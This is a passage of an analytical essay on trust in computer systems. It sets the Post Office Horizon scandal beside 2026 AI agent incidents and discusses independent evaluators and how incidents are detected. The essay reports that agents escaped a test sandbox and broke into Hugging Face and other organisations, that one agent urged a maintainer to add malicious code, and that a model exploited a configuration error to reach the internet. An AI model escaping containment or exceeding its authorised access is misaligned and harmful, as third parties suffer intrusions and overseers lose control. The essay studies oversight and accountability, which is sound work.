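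A group of 555 former subpostmasters took the Post Office to the High Court, and in 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that Horizon's bugs could cause false shortfalls. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024, about 15 years after the first published stories. The Metropolitan Police are still investigating.

### The presumption today

The legal presumption that computer evidence is reliable, which helped convict the subpostmasters, is still in force even though their convictions have been overturned. In January 2025 the British government invited evidence on the presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Mayer Brown describes proposals to keep it in a modified form. In March 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords complained of the "absurdity" that the law still held computer evidence to be reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's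 *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). A minister, Lord Stockwood, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", as GRIP reports in *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

The delay is partly practical. Fraud cases can involve thousands of digital documents, and prosecutors use phone messages in many rape cases. If they had to prove that every phone and server was working, trials could take much longer. The ministry suggests treating ordinary messages differently from software-generated evidence. It also admits that no new presumption would stop someone willing to mislead the court, though defendants might be better able to challenge the evidence they were shown.

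In the invented example, a certificate that Horizon was right about 99.5% of branches would have been true but helped nobody. A list of its known bugs, with the dates and branches affected, could have helped an innocent defendant a great deal. A reform that made owners disclose their systems' errors would probably do more good than one that made them vouch for the systems' general quality. This would matter for AI too, since the presumption, as the ministry describes it, covers evidence generated by any software.

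### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents in an environment meant to be isolated, with some safeguards switched off. They got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, nobody had intended this, and the agents did it while trying to solve the test.

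Anthropic was also affected. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that the company's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent urged the maintainer of an open-source project (the person who decides which changes to accept) to add malicious code, but he refused. An agent may still need a person's approval, though, as with the 500 people asked for a server, it might need only one tired maintainer to agree.

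People disagreed about whom to distrust after the Hugging Face attack. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to talk of AI "going rogue" because it takes attention away from the company. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). He is right that OpenAI was responsible for the test. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a reasonable person could have lost trust in both the company and the models.

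OpenAI was eventually more forthcoming than Cruise. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first and learned only the following week that OpenAI's models were behind it. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive demanded that OpenAI release the details for others to study (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, 2026). OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and outside researchers published theirs the same day.

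OpenAI also searched for other cases. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the July attack the most severe it has found. A company that searches its records this way will look worse than one that never does, so if customers and officials judge developers by the number of incidents they admit to, they will reward those that search least carefully.

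### Who withdrew what

OpenAI made the most visible withdrawals of trust. In August it said it had paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). In September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The same month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

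These decisions delayed OpenAI's work, so they are better evidence of concern than a statement would be, but the delays were short. Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research described further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

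Public authorities have mostly asked questions so far. Reuters reported on 30 September that a Federal Trade Commission official had confirmed an investigation of several AI companies, and Axios had earlier reported that Senator Josh Hawley was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Neither investigation took away anything comparable to Cruise's permits. California could stop Cruise at once because a robotaxi company needs a licence to operate, whereas OpenAI had no equivalent licence that authorities could revoke.

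Customers seem to have withdrawn very little trust. In early August, Forlini wrote in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) that the attack was costing OpenAI millions. But at the end of September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, up from more than $40 billion in mid-August reports. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and such a large jump in six weeks is hard to believe, but both are hard to reconcile with a mass departure of customers.

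Customers may have had sensible reasons to stay. They could not use the model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged such behaviour as unsafe. Someone who uses ChatGPT to draft letters could conclude that the incident didn't affect that use. Contracts, habit and the lack of a clearly safer supplier probably kept others from leaving. Polls taken after the summer don't show a clear change of opinion either. But the risk from an agent that breaks out of a test falls mostly on third parties like Hugging Face, which can't respond by cancelling a subscription.

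### Outside evaluators

People who can't judge an AI company's claims may be able to rely on someone who can. After the July attack, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and that it thinks the investigations could take weeks or months. Investigators would examine, among other things, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

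On 15 October Anthropic announced a longer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), under which six METR researchers would get company laptops, office space and nearly the same access as employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers still need its approval to publish.

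In November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which brings in METR, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Both companies had also signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

A clean report should reassure people more if the evaluators were likely to find any problem and tell the public. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious hidden problem, and that evaluators never raise a false alarm. If they would find and report a real problem half the time, a clean report lowers the chance to 11%. If they would do so nine times out of ten, it falls to 2.4%. If they would do so only one time in five, it falls only to 16.7%, even if they are highly respected.

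Three things could keep that detection rate low. First, the team may be too small for the job. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of them. Second, redactions can hide the reasons for a conclusion. Third, the company may be able to end the arrangement, as the Post Office did when it got rid of its outside investigators.

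METR's work at Anthropic gives an early idea of how serious the second problem is. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under an earlier agreement, not the new scheme. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

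That may be a good reason to redact, but it leaves readers trusting METR where they used to trust Anthropic. This is still progress if METR has less reason to mislead them. Anthropic's announcement says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Readers can also learn more from METR's approval because METR has shown that it will disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

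But the same few evaluators now work for several companies. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed Anthropic's risk report, has staff embedded at Anthropic, and is one of OpenAI's four assessors. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, that problem could go unnoticed at both companies.

### Mechanisms and frequency

A case report can show that something is possible and how it came about. Horizon shows that people can keep relying on a machine long after evidence of its errors becomes public. Reliance survived because the accused had to prove the fault, while their accuser held the records. An hour-long laboratory experiment could not have revealed this, because its participants have no careers to protect or past court convictions to defend.

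Such reports are much worse evidence of how often these things happen, because people write them only about failures that came to light. Suppose 100 companies hide a serious fault, outsiders discover 10 of them, and all 10 lose their licences. The case reports would show every company that hid a fault losing its licence, though 90 were never caught. Cruise is therefore good evidence that concealment can be ruinous when it is discovered, but the Quinn Emanuel report doesn't show whether companies do better on average by being honest.

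A rate also needs a denominator. Waymo publishes its mileage, so people can argue about whether 3 serious crashes in about 271 million miles is a good record. We can't judge the number of organisations that OpenAI contacted in the same way unless we know how many tasks its agents carried out and how thoroughly the company searched its logs. Developers could report both with each incident, and embedded evaluators could check a random sample of the logs for incidents the company had missed. If they found 5 in a sample of 1% of the runs, and the company had reported 50 in all, the true total would probably be in the hundreds.
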